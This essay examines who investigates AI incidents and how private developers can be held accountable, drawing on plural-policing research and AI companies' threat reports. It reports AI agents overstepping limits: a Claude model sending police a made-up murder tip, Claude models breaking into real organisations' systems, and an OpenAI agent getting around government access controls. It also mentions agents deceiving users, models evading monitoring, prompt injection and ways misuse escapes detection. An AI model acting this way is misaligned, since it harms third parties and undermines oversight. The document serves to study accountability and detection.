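# Private investigation of and response to AI incidents, and who holds it accountable

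## Who investigates AI incidents, and what accountability means

Private investigation of AI incidents is the work that companies and non-profits do when someone misuses an AI system or an AI agent causes harm on its own. It includes detecting the incident, finding out who or what was behind it, closing accounts, warning victims and deciding whether to tell the police. AI companies do much of this themselves, largely because the evidence is on their servers. Criminologists have long studied a similar arrangement, in which private guards and security firms work alongside the police, and have asked who can hold them accountable.

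Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic, which makes Claude, found and cut off several groups of hackers who were using Claude to steal data for extortion. It suspected them of ties to the criminal collective ShinyHunters. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the hackers took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to pressure the provider into paying a ransom.

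On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model sent the Philadelphia police a made-up witness tip about an unsolved murder while performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Anthropic discovered this on 28 September, and the police learned of it only when the company told them on 7 October, as ABC News reported in *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

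In both cases, Anthropic's employees were the first to investigate what Claude had done. The Philadelphia police had held the tip for more than eleven weeks, but the department had flagged it as spam and it never reached a homicide investigator. In the hacking case, Anthropic itself decided whom to tell, and it shared intelligence with authorities and other companies "where appropriate".

### What counts as an AI incident

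An AI incident is an event in which the use or behaviour of an AI system causes or nearly causes harm. It is a misuse incident if a person or group deliberately uses the system to do harm. It is an agent incident if an AI agent takes a harmful or unauthorised action that no person directed. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by acting on its own, for example by browsing websites, running code or filling in forms.

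*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions of an AI incident, which differ on whether near misses count. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, counts only events that actually harm health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The EU's AI Act has a narrower category, the "serious incident", which also requires actual harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that anyone can contribute to, includes "near harm" as well. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, mostly requires death, injury or catastrophe, but a case where a model deceives its own developer to escape monitoring can count before anyone is harmed if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

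Most of these definitions would exclude the Philadelphia tip, which apparently harmed nobody. The OECD would probably class it as a "hazard", its word for an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, and it fits none of California's categories. But a different false tip might get past the spam filter and send detectives after an innocent person. Aviation and healthcare collect data on near misses as well as accidents to find root causes, as Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025). The broad definition also suits the study of investigations better, because investigators usually have to start before they know whether anyone was harmed.

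Misuse and agent incidents can be hard to tell apart. Ezell and colleagues count any event in which the use of an agent leads to harm, including prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page and the agent obeys them. Prompt injection belongs with misuse because a person directed the harm, even though the agent was working for someone else. Between April and July 2026, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations during tests of their hacking skills. Claude had been told to break in, but it had also been told that its surroundings were a simulation with no internet access, which was false because of what Anthropic described as a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner. These were agent incidents because nobody had told Claude to target those organisations.

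An agent incident can also happen without the agent disobeying its instructions. In Philadelphia, Claude's instructions barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out sending a form.

### What each investigator can see

Developers, the companies that build AI models and run the services people use them through, start an investigation with the best records. They can read what a user typed and what the model answered. For an agent, they may also have a log of its actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Ezell and colleagues argue that investigators need such records to work out why an agent went wrong. In the ShinyHunters case, Anthropic could describe how one French-speaking operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys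 that programmers had left in the code.

But a company can hold the records of an incident without having read them. Anthropic found the three break-ins by scanning roughly 141,000 test transcripts. That review missed a separate batch, as SecurityWeek reported in *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, and a later scan found another break-in, from January 2026. The name on an account can also mislead. The ShinyHunters suspects spent about three weeks attacking new targets with an AI access key that belonged to an earlier victim, so anyone who relied on the account name alone would have investigated that victim first.

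Platforms (social networks, messaging apps, code hosts, cloud providers) see posts, uploads and traffic. The French-speaking operator ran the search for passwords on ten machines in Amazon's cloud, sent the results to a Telegram group and collected stolen access tokens for the code host GitHub. Amazon, Telegram and GitHub could each have seen part of this activity, but not the operator's work with Claude.

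Victims rely on their own systems to detect an intrusion, and they may notice nothing. Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026) reports that two of the three organisations Claude entered had not noticed. Days before the article appeared, OpenAI had disclosed a similar intrusion at the start-up Hugging Face. Some harm, however, is visible only to the people affected. Sidhu and colleagues note that when an incident's effects are diffuse, developers may have no way of detecting it, so detection depends on reports from those people.

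Security firms and forensic contractors examine malware, network traffic and compromised machines, often for many clients, so they can recognise a method that any one victim would see only once. In July 2026 Microsoft's threat intelligence team published a report on CaptiveCrunch, its name for a technique for stealing data and delivering malware. Two months later Anthropic reported finding the same technique in the work of a group that used Claude. Microsoft's report and Anthropic's account logs covered different parts of one operation.

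Non-profit evaluators test models and gather evidence from more than one developer. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. This criterion is stricter than the definition of an agent incident given above, and the Philadelphia tip might not meet it. Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both overreach (knowingly going beyond the task) and deception. Evaluators can run their own experiments, but otherwise they depend on what developers publish or agree to show them.

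Incident databases have the least direct access to evidence. The OECD's monitor works from news coverage, while the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository also accept reports from the public. Ezell and colleagues say these contributions usually lack sensitive material, such as an agent's chain of thought, because they are voluntary. The OECD's entry on the Claude break-ins, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), opens with a short AI-generated summary and gives the number of organisations as three, the figure in Anthropic's first disclosure. Such databases are useful for counting and comparing incidents, but they can do little to correct a developer's miscount.

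Sidhu and colleagues rightly conclude that detecting harm requires many actors, because no single actor can see every potential sign of it. But the developer generally has the fullest record of what the AI system did, and unless a law or court intervenes, the developer decides who else can see that record.

### Policing and the police

Policing is a function that includes watching for wrongdoing, finding out who did it and stopping them. The police are one of many institutions that perform it. Criminologists call it plural policing when public, private and voluntary bodies all do so.

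Loader, in *Governing policing in the 21st Century*, an essay from the winter of 1999–2000, saw liberal democracies moving "from police to policing". He described a loose network in which the state had become one source of order among several, and he sorted its members by where they stood in relation to government. Each of his five forms has at least a rough counterpart in AI:

- Policing by government is what public bodies do directly, above all through police forces. In 2026 an OpenAI agent got around the access controls on an Australian government site for Medicare statistics and obtained non-public data, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese ordered a forensic probe, according to Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026).
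- Policing through government is work that public bodies pay others to do. Loader's example is a local council that hires commercial patrols for its tenants. If Australia were to give part of its probe to a private forensic firm, that would be the same thing.
- Policing above government crosses borders, as Europol does. The OECD's incident monitor is an AI example, though a weak one, since it records incidents and has no power to investigate them.
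- Policing beyond government is commercial: guards, alarms, CCTV. Developers' own investigators belong here. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* sets out the company's routine as detecting suspicious activity, investigating it, attributing it to someone "where the evidence allows", banning the accounts, strengthening safeguards and sharing what it has learned.
- Policing below government is what citizens do for themselves, such as street patrols. The volunteers who send reports to the AI Incident Database come close, and the database keeps a leaderboard to encourage them.

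The scheme doesn't fit perfectly. METR, for example, is neither a business nor a citizens' patrol. More importantly, police have less access to a developer's logs than to a shopping centre, where an officer can walk in and there may be witnesses if a guard behaves badly. To see the logs, police need the company's cooperation or a legal demand, and to make a legal demand they must first know that there is something to ask for.

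Loader had two worries about the new arrangement. Markets would supply security to people who could pay and neglect those who could not, and governments would lose their grip on policing that they no longer carried out themselves. He called the resulting centres of power "thinly accountable" to democratic supervision, where citizens could monitor them at all. (Scholars have since divided over the state's proper role, with nodal governance giving it no automatic priority among the bodies that provide security, and anchored pluralism requiring it to authorise, regulate and balance the others.)

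### What accountability means

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens's 2007 article about the European Union, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to whom the actor answers. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens wanted a definition that would let researchers establish whether accountability was present, whereas in everyday use "accountable" is often little more than a compliment for an organisation that behaves openly and well.

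Under this definition, a forum can be a court, an auditor or a journalist, as well as the actor's boss. The consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as damaging publicity, and they may come from someone other than the forum. An ombudsman, for example, usually exposes a failure and leaves parliament to apply the pressure. Consequences must be possible, though they need not occur in every case. If they are not possible, the actor is merely supplying information. Bovens was writing about public officials and agencies, but nothing in the definition excludes companies.

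Openness alone does not meet the standard. A threat report, in which a developer or security firm describes misuse it has found and stopped, can be detailed and honest and still fall short, because its publisher addresses the public at large rather than a specific forum, chooses which cases to include, and need not take questions. Bovens does accept press conferences as an informal way of giving account and voluntary audits as a self-imposed one. A developer that publishes regularly and answers reporters' questions is therefore perhaps accountable, but only weakly, because it can end the obligation whenever it likes.

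Later scholarship has kept the same sequence of explanation, debate and consequences. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* also quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who says accountability involves "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility". Establishing the facts is awkward in AI incidents because the developer often does this for its own model, and the forum then has to judge the developer using evidence the developer provided.

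For practical purposes, Bovens's definition comes down to four questions. Who answers, to whom, on what information, and with what consequence?

Anthropic answered to the police department, the White House and the public for the false tip in Philadelphia. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that the company told the police on a Wednesday and said it would publish its own account that Friday. The police had the tip and the time it arrived, but relied on Anthropic for nearly everything else. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable" and said the company must strengthen its safeguards, but its statement imposed no penalty.

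Albanese similarly complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the Medicare breach, ABC News reported in *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). He was better placed on the third question because his government owned the website and its investigators could compare OpenAI's account with their own records.

The answers are least satisfying in the ShinyHunters case. Anthropic published its findings and passed intelligence to authorities and companies it chose. It is hard to name a body that would have had both the right to question Anthropic and the records to check its answers if the company had suspected the wrong people or overlooked a victim.

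## What research on plural policing says about private power

In the ShinyHunters case, it was hard to name anyone who could check Anthropic's work, a problem that criminologists who study private security would recognise. According to Lister and Jones (2016), in *Plural Policing and the Challenge of Democratic Accountability*, the private security workforce in England and Wales is much larger than that of the police. Most researchers in the field accept that private policing will continue. They disagree about whether the state should have final authority over it, and about how well other bodies can restrain a private force when the state does not.

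### Governing the network

Clifford Shearing, who has written about private security since around 1980, is the best-known advocate of nodal governance, the view that security comes from a network of "nodes", organisations that authorise policing, carry it out, or both. Cooper-Knock, Berg and Diphoorn (2023), in *Publics of policing*, describe how researchers map each node's technologies, resources, institutions and "mentality" (how its members think about security) without assuming that any node is central. *A nodal perspective of governance* uses the term "Robinson Crusoe nodes" for those that can work in relative isolation and may hardly belong to a network at all.

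*Polycentric Security Governance and Sustainable Development in the Global South* (Berg and Shearing, 2020) starts from the fact that states never achieved a monopoly on policing. In South Africa, private guards now outnumber the police and armed forces combined by about three to one. By contrast, the legal historian F. W. Maitland wrote in 1885 of a single public peace "swallowing up" many private ones.

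Berg and Shearing also start from the premise that knowing who provides security does not settle who benefits from it. A government may serve a party or an elite, and a private body may make a street safer for people who pay it nothing. So they treat the state as one node among many and ask where people lack protection, what would close the gap, and who is best placed to do it. Regulation remains important, but both public and private bodies can provide it.

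In *Nodal Governance, Democracy, and the New 'Denizens'*, Shearing identifies local capacity and knowledge as the main virtue of nodal governance. He wants poor communities to have more control over their own affairs and does not argue for leaving security to the market. He and the political scientist David Bayley also proposed publicly funded vouchers or block grants that would let these communities buy policing for themselves.

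In the ShinyHunters case, the nodal approach would include Anthropic, Amazon, Telegram, GitHub, the victims and the police. The practical problem would be getting them to combine their evidence.

### Anchoring security in the state

Ian Loader and the legal theorist Neil Walker developed anchored pluralism in reply. As Cooper-Knock and colleagues describe it, the argument begins with the claim that security is a "thick" public good. People produce and share a thin public good together only because they have to, while a thick one has a social value of its own. The thickest public goods help to create the community that enjoys them. If everyone in a country can expect the same protection, they have some reason to think of themselves as members of one society.

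Loader and Walker think markets are bad at supplying a good of this kind. *The 'three pillars model of regulation'* (Stiernstedt, Button and colleagues) lists their objections. Competition may fill the market with cheap services that leave people less safe. Unequal buying power may give the most security to the people at least risk. And selling security as separate products to individual buyers erodes the trust and solidarity that equal protection depends on.

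Loader and Walker conclude that many bodies may provide security, but that the state can and should anchor it through its power to supervise and legislate. They call the state "a physical and psychological bully" and expect it to "tend towards stupidity", but still consider it "indispensable" for sustaining a public interest in policing.

Loader had sketched the institutions for this in his essay at the turn of the century. National, regional and local policing commissions would write policing plans, award contracts, inspect the results and buy services for disadvantaged areas. Ian Blair, a senior London police officer, had a rival plan in which the police would train and accredit private patrols. Loader had doubts about that plan because it would make "a regulator out of a provider".

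Both schools accept private provision and want someone to regulate it, so they are closer than they sound. They differ mainly on what should happen when the network fails somebody. Shearing would look for whichever node could repair the damage, while Loader and Walker want a public authority with the standing to step in and overrule the others.

### The politics that both leave out

The political scientist Adam White argues that nodal governance neglects political economy, meaning the power and money that shape who polices whom. Scarpello (2016), in *The partial turn to politics in plural policing studies*, extends this criticism to anchored pluralism. He argues that nodal governance is a theory of how policing works and might improve, and anchored pluralism is a theory of how it ought to work, but neither can explain why certain bodies do the policing in one place and not in another.

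Scarpello's summary of research in the Niger Delta shows that a map listing the police and a company as separate nodes can miss that the company is helping to pay for the police. Private security companies there may not carry firearms, so police officers join them on secondment. The companies top up the officers' wages and supervise them, though the officers still take orders from their own commanders. Oil companies also pay for and control unarmed "spy police", who have police powers only on company property. Shell alone had 1,200 of them.

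According to White's history of the British security industry, companies lobbied for decades after the Second World War for a law to regulate them, because they believed it would give them the same legitimacy as the police. After 1979, Margaret Thatcher's governments brought market methods into public services and contracted out more security work. The companies then became content to regulate themselves and presented security as just another service. They had wanted a law for what it would do for them. An AI developer may back a bill for the same reason, so its support is weak evidence that the bill would constrain it.

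Cooper-Knock and colleagues argue that anchored pluralism idealises the state. They say every police force serves "a public" rather than "the public". They cite research from Kenya, Brazil, India and the United States on police who target marginalised people and leave them "over policed and under protected". They consider these faults structural, so they think reform will not remove them.

This is a serious objection to the idea that the state acts for everyone, but a weaker one to the more modest argument for the state based on its powers. Unlike a security firm or a non-profit, a court can force a company to hand over records. That power is useful to a victim even in a country whose police treat other people badly. Cooper-Knock and colleagues take no position on how to organise policing, so they offer no other way to get those records.

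### Whom private police serve

In 1983 Shearing and his fellow criminologist Philip Stenning argued that private policing has a "client-defined" mandate, meaning that guards protect whatever the client wants protected, while the police are supposed to enforce the law for everyone. Lister and Jones note that admirers of private policing consider this an advantage, because they see guards as focused on preventing losses and the police as slow and preoccupied with punishment.

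The mandate also gives clients a reason to avoid the courts. A shopkeeper mainly wants to stop losing stock. Barring the thief and moving the expensive goods may achieve that, whereas a prosecution takes up staff time and publicizes the shop's weak security. If the shopkeeper prefers to settle the matter quietly, the guards have little reason to insist on calling the police. Property law gives them most of the powers they need, because an owner can exclude people and make a search a condition of entry, as stadiums and nightclubs do.

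The arrangement may harm people outside it. Lister and the criminologist Adam Crawford studied a scheme in northern England in which residents paid for extra policing. People in the neighbouring area felt that the scheme had taken police attention away from them and pushed crime into their village. These were perceptions, not measured changes in crime. But the officers in the scheme were public police under contract, so a paying client can draw even public officers away from other people.

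*The Private Role in Public Safety* (Heydari, 2022) explains that most constitutional limits on policing in the United States bind only the government and those whose conduct courts treat as government action. The legal scholar David Sklansky found that courts had exempted private police from the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches and seizures, and from the *Miranda* rules on warning suspects before questioning. Another legal scholar, Elizabeth Joh, described how private police can gather evidence by methods the law forbids to public officers and then hand it over for use at trial, which is known as the "silver platter". But courts typically apply the Constitution to employees of private prisons, and some recent statutes on surveillance technology cover data that private companies collect.

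### Answering to partners and the public

Julie Berg's fieldwork in South Africa is the best evidence here that private security can serve people besides its client, even without close legal supervision. For her doctoral thesis, *Polycentric security governance* (2015), she interviewed people, observed them at work and read documents in the improvement districts of Cape Town and Johannesburg. A district forms when most businesses in an area agree to pay an extra municipal charge. In Cape Town a non-profit company then runs the district and usually hires private guards, who patrol alongside the police.

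Berg and Shearing found that managers in six Cape Town districts had shifted their approach to security over time, from gates and exclusion towards social development. Some of their work was outside their districts' borders. The districts' guards relied less on force than private guards elsewhere in South Africa did.

Berg and Shearing trace the change to several pressures:

- The districts needed partners. Their managers felt they lacked power and legitimacy, so they spent a long time winning the trust of the South African Police Service, which could use force on their behalf. The police eventually cooperated because the districts had resources they could use. To keep the relationship going, managers supported police work that did not directly benefit their own members.
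- The districts also needed visitors. Armed and aggressive guards would have put off the public that the businesses wanted to attract.
- Guards had to satisfy the managers who hired them, and those managers cared about their standing with the police, politicians and the public. Stiernstedt and colleagues likewise cite a 2013 study by Berg on how local contracts can support strong governance.

In *Private Security's Accountabilities within Polycentric Assemblages* (2020), Berg and Shearing describe "horizontal or circular" accountability, in which partners watch one another and most of the pressure comes from relationships rather than legislation.

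The finding is compatible with Shearing and Stenning's client-defined mandate, because the guards still did what their clients wanted, and in these districts the clients wanted public approval. Berg and Shearing chose the districts because they worked well and they wanted to learn why. They acknowledge that arrangements elsewhere in the country often fail, so the study shows that horizontal accountability can happen, but not how often it does. The state was also involved. A by-law created the districts, the municipality levied the charge, and the police supplied the force that managers wanted to borrow.

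### Contracts and democratic control

Lister and Jones are more sceptical about what partners and contracts can achieve. They assess plural policing in England and Wales against seven democratic criteria: equity, service delivery, responsiveness, distribution of power, information, redress and participation.

Private security firms do well on some measures of accountability. A customer can drop a poor company, and the company can sack a bad guard more easily than a police force can dismiss an officer. But a contract makes the firm answer to its customer, mostly about costs and outputs, and confidentiality clauses often hide the terms from everyone else. Someone mistreated by a guard may not know who authorised the guard, and private policing has no equivalent of the formal police complaints system. People seldom complain to outside bodies even when they have strong grounds.

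Licensing fills only part of the gap. A 2001 law created the Security Industry Authority, which licenses individual guards, door staff and private investigators and can revoke their licences. When Lister and Jones wrote, approval for companies was voluntary and the scheme left out in-house guards, who work directly for the business they protect. Providers came under different rules, and no body oversaw the local network as a whole.

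They also cite research by Crawford, Lister and others that found a very different situation in northern England from the one in Cape Town. The English policing bodies often failed to share information or cooperate, and some municipal patrol staff worried that they would lose residents' trust if they worked closely with the police. A network of many bodies does not guarantee that they will check one another.

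Heydari argues that public policing frequently fails to meet Lister and Jones's criteria, which would weaken their case. Most American prosecutors and sheriffs run for election unopposed. Police departments withhold body-camera footage, and officers and prosecutors sometimes engage in "parallel construction", inventing a false source for evidence to hide the real one. One court granted immunity to officers who had used a Taser on a man soaked in petrol, knowing that it would set him alight. Private people can make policing more open, as the filming of George Floyd's murder did. Heydari concludes that the line between public and private is "a poor proxy for harm", and that lawmakers should regulate both sides so that neither can be used to avoid the rules.

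He argues persuasively that handing an investigation to the police does not by itself make it accountable. But people have a right, even if a weak one, to request a police department's records and challenge a refusal in court. Open-records laws generally do not give them the same right to a private company's records.

### Where the comparison with AI developers breaks down

A guard firm usually faces outside checks, since its customer can replace it and a licensing body can inspect its staff. An AI developer, by contrast, combines the roles of landlord, client and guard. It writes the rules for using its models, holds the logs, investigates breaches and chooses the penalty. In an agent incident, its own product has also done the harm. When Claude sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police, Anthropic was like a shopping-centre manager investigating a complaint about his own guard while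 holding the only copy of the CCTV footage.

AI developers resemble companies with in-house security more than they resemble guard firms, so research on guard firms may be a poor guide to them. *Why criminal justice scholars should study twenty-first century corporate security* argues that the literature on public police and contract guards cannot adequately explain corporate security. Bures and Carrapico, in *Private Security beyond Private Military and Security Companies*, draw attention to businesses that perform security functions but make their money from something else. Developers fit that description because they mainly sell access to models. Few customers choose a model for the quality of the company's investigations, so competition puts little pressure on developers to investigate well. A dissatisfied customer can switch to another developer, but the original developer still holds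 the logs of past incidents.

Companies that store records for American police departments are a closer parallel. In *Surveillance, Profits, and the Police*, a report for the American Civil Liberties Union, Stanley and Yu (2026) ask how a department could investigate such a vendor without the vendor finding out, and what would stop the vendor from altering evidence. A file's hash, a short code computed from its contents, can reveal tampering, but it offers little protection if the vendor also stores the hash. Outside testing can also be difficult. Flock, which makes licence-plate readers, controls its devices through the cloud and has prevented the security research company IPVM from testing them.

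Stanley and Yu mostly describe what vendors could do, and they do not document a case of altered evidence. They do report one apparent abuse of access. Records that a resident of Dunwoody, Georgia, obtained indicated that Flock employees regularly watched live camera feeds, including some from a Jewish community centre's gymnastics area. The city had to approve a contract with Flock and could argue over it, whereas the Philadelphia police received Claude's tip without having hired Claude.

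The pressures that Berg and Shearing found in Cape Town look weaker for AI developers. The districts courted the police because they needed the police to use force on their behalf. A developer can close an account without help and needs the police only if it wants someone arrested. Much of the dependence runs the other way, because the police may badly need the developer's logs. Reputation is also a weaker pressure when the public cannot see the conduct. Usually only the user notices that an account has been closed, whereas passers-by notice an aggressive guard.

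But other organisations sometimes have their own evidence about an incident. Microsoft had evidence about CaptiveCrunch, and Australia had records of the Medicare breach. Horizontal accountability is most likely to work in cases like these, where another organisation can check the developer's account against evidence the developer did not supply.

Developers should be easier to inspect than guards in one respect, because a log can preserve exactly what a user typed and what the model did, while a dispute over what happened in a shop's back room may depend on conflicting accounts. An outsider with access to the logs could repeat much of the original investigation. Privacy would limit what the outsider could see, and logs can be incomplete, but the main obstacle is getting permission to see them.

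### What developers' conduct can test

These positions lead to different expectations about AI developers:

- If the client-defined mandate carries over, developers will work hardest on misuse that threatens their own service, customers or reputation. They will also close accounts far more often than they call the police or go to court. Frequent police referrals in cases where the company had nothing to gain would count against this.
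- If horizontal accountability carries over, security firms, platforms and victims with evidence of their own will correct developers' findings, and developers will change their conduct in response. It will have failed if the others mostly repeat what the developer has told them.
- Loader and Walker's position implies that people who are not customers will fare badly wherever disclosure is voluntary, and that legal duties will bring out facts which companies would have kept to themselves. Their case for the state would be weaker if voluntary disclosures proved just as prompt and complete.
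- Joh's work suggests that prosecutors will make use of company evidence that the police could not lawfully have gathered in the same way. Courts could prevent this by holding both to the same rules.
- If Heydari is right, public agencies that investigate AI incidents will sometimes delay, withhold records and protect themselves too, and will need outside checks of their own.

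## How companies detect misuse of their AI

AI companies use software to scan what people do with their models, and employees then examine a much smaller number of accounts. The companies publish an outline of this process but withhold the details, because a full description would help attackers avoid detection.

### From a warning to a case

Much of the scanning software consists of classifiers, models that sort activity into categories such as harmless and suspicious. Google uses them on Gemini, its main AI model, alongside protections built into the model. Anthropic also uses probes, which check a model's internal activity for signs of misuse as it runs.

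In one of the simpler checks, Anthropic compares uploads with the hashes of known child abuse material. According to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearinghouse, in the first half of 2026. Hash matching produced 12,614 of them, and a classifier that looks for material not yet catalogued produced another 2,018.

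Companies have no catalogue to match most misuse against, because a scammer's message may look like anyone else's. So they also consider the account, including where its user appears to be. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, for example, and Anthropic may ban accounts created in unsupported countries.

Companies sometimes first learn of misuse from other companies or from users. OpenAI's February threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), describes an investigation that began with a lead from Meta about a ChatGPT user who was writing pro-Russian articles about African politics. Meta banned the Facebook pages that carried some of the user's posts. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes using both user reports and the company's own detection for the parts of Claude that this EU law on online services covers.

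Investigators then try to work out what the user was doing, often by searching the public internet for text that the model wrote. OpenAI found that one user had asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and that six X accounts had each posted a different one. One tweet got more than 150,000 views and another got 57. ChatGPT's logs alone would not have shown whether anyone had posted the tweets or how many people had seen them.

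Companies also group accounts that seem to belong to the same operation. OpenAI calls such a group a cluster. In one case, users in Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay were writing about Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Some produced articles, and others produced comments on them for different social media accounts to post. Any one of these users might have passed for a translator or an opinionated reader, but together they were faking a grassroots campaign.

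OpenAI's report gives no threshold for opening a case. Anthropic has published a scoring method for ranking cases, though it applied the method to accounts it had already banned. The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines the threat the user poses, the model's contribution to the harm and the severity of the actual or potential impact.

Security analysts traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the risk zero. Anthropic adds its three components instead. Suppose a user scores 30 for threat, 30 for the model's contribution and zero for impact, because there is no sign of a victim yet. Multiplying these scores gives zero, but adding them gives 60, so the user still counts as a risk. Addition can also give a high score to a beginner who means no harm but accidentally produces a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw). Anthropic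 gives this example itself and thinks such a conversation is worth flagging.

### The 832 accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) used this score in a study of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The researchers summarised what each user had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. They recorded 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

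About two thirds of the accounts (560) had used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 had used it for lateral movement, or spreading from one machine to others inside a network. AI companies have their clearest advantage over the police while someone is still writing malware. At that stage there is usually no victim to report a crime, but the company can already see the work and stop helping with it.

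The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its risk score (0.27). The group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more. The group stood out because it had built software around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that let Claude carry out many stages of an attack autonomously. ATT&CK has no category for this, so an investigator who only counted techniques would have thought the group ordinary. Anthropic is now developing ways to detect such attacks.

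The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues see this as evidence that attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, although they accept that better detection may have contributed. The score also draws on Anthropic's classifiers, so changes to those classifiers could have raised it even if attackers had behaved the same way. However, attackers also used Claude less to develop tools and more to look up accounts on a target's systems, which suggests that they already had access to those systems and is consistent with the researchers' interpretation.

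### What the threat reports cover

Anthropic's September 2026 report, which includes the ShinyHunters case, covers seven areas:

- cyber operations
- influence operations
- surveillance
- scams and fraud
- biological misuse
- the development of conventional weapons
- distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers

OpenAI's February report covers a narrower range. Its seven cases are two scams, four covert influence operations and an apparent attempt to recruit American officials through a fake consulting firm. OpenAI also publishes reports on one or two operations at a time.

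The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* focuses on hackers working for the governments of China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. It also covers malware and attempts to copy Gemini.

We can infer little from these differences about who misuses which model. Anthropic published a chapter on biological misuse and OpenAI's February report has none, but that could reflect what each company looked for or chose to publish.

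The companies also work from different evidence. OpenAI mostly combines its account records with what it can find online. Google can also draw on its Mandiant business, which investigates computer break-ins for clients, and the May edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* uses Mandiant's cases alongside evidence from Gemini. This lets Google connect a conversation to what happened next. For example, it saw one group use Gemini to look for email addresses and account credentials, then soon afterwards target all of those accounts in a phishing campaign aimed at Ukraine and the defence sector.

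Google also found malware, which it named HONESTCUE, that prompts Gemini to write part of its code while it runs. Google thinks the request would probably look innocent to anyone who did not know that malware had sent it. A classifier given only the conversation would have had little evidence of misuse, and Google understood the request because it had samples of the malware.

### What no company sees

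In October 2025 a user whom OpenAI links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the user returned and asked it to polish a status report that clearly described the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI then found matching hashtags and memes online, though they had reached very few people.

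If the user had not come back, OpenAI might have recorded the refusal as a success. The user's other status reports described an operation with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese AI models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, running on its own equipment. A developer has no conversations to scan or account to close when someone runs its model on their own equipment, and better classifiers at OpenAI or Anthropic cannot detect such use.

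Operators also divide their work between different companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that a growing number of them seemed to be doing this. One Russian operation used ChatGPT to write video prompts that appeared to be for other companies' models. Each developer sees only the activity on its own models, which may look harmless. Companies can share leads, as Meta did with OpenAI, but only if one of them recognises that what it has seen is worth sharing.

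Much of the harm happens outside the chat. OpenAI banned a Cambodian network that was running a romance scam on Indonesian men, and estimated that it was probably defrauding hundreds of victims a month. Most of the evidence came from what the scammers had typed, including daily reports on how much money they hoped to take from each victim. OpenAI could not verify these claims, though a bank or a victim might have been able to. In the case of the fake consulting firm, OpenAI could not even tell whether anyone had sent the emails that ChatGPT drafted.

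Influence operations may use AI for only a small part of their work. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that started with AI-generated social media posts and led to the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that researchers said the institute had falsely claimed them as affiliates. Their statements support OpenAI's finding with evidence from outside its logs.

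In October 2026 OpenAI exposed another Russian front, a research centre in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that local employees had written much of the centre's output themselves and apparently did not know whom they were working for. An Iranian operation in the same report had used seven fake journalists to place nearly 100 articles. The earliest appeared in July 2025, more than a year before OpenAI's report, though the operators may not have used ChatGPT throughout.

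A company also cannot search conversations it no longer has, and detection often happens late, as it did with the Philadelphia tip and the January break-in. If Anthropic had already deleted its records of those incidents, even a better scan would have found nothing. Keeping ordinary users' conversations longer would help investigators, but it would also leave more private material for employees to read or thieves to steal.

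### Why there is no rate of misuse

None of these publications can show how common misuse is. Anthropic says the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. Guru and colleagues chose their 832 accounts because Anthropic had enough detail about them to identify the techniques. Both choices make sense for a study of attackers' methods, but they mean the totals don't measure how many attackers there are.

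Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, compared with the 1.45 million it reported for the second half of 2025. These totals include accounts banned for breaking the terms of service or signing up from an unsupported country, and one person can open many accounts. The published totals don't show whether the nearly eightfold rise came from more users, more misuse, stricter enforcement or better software.

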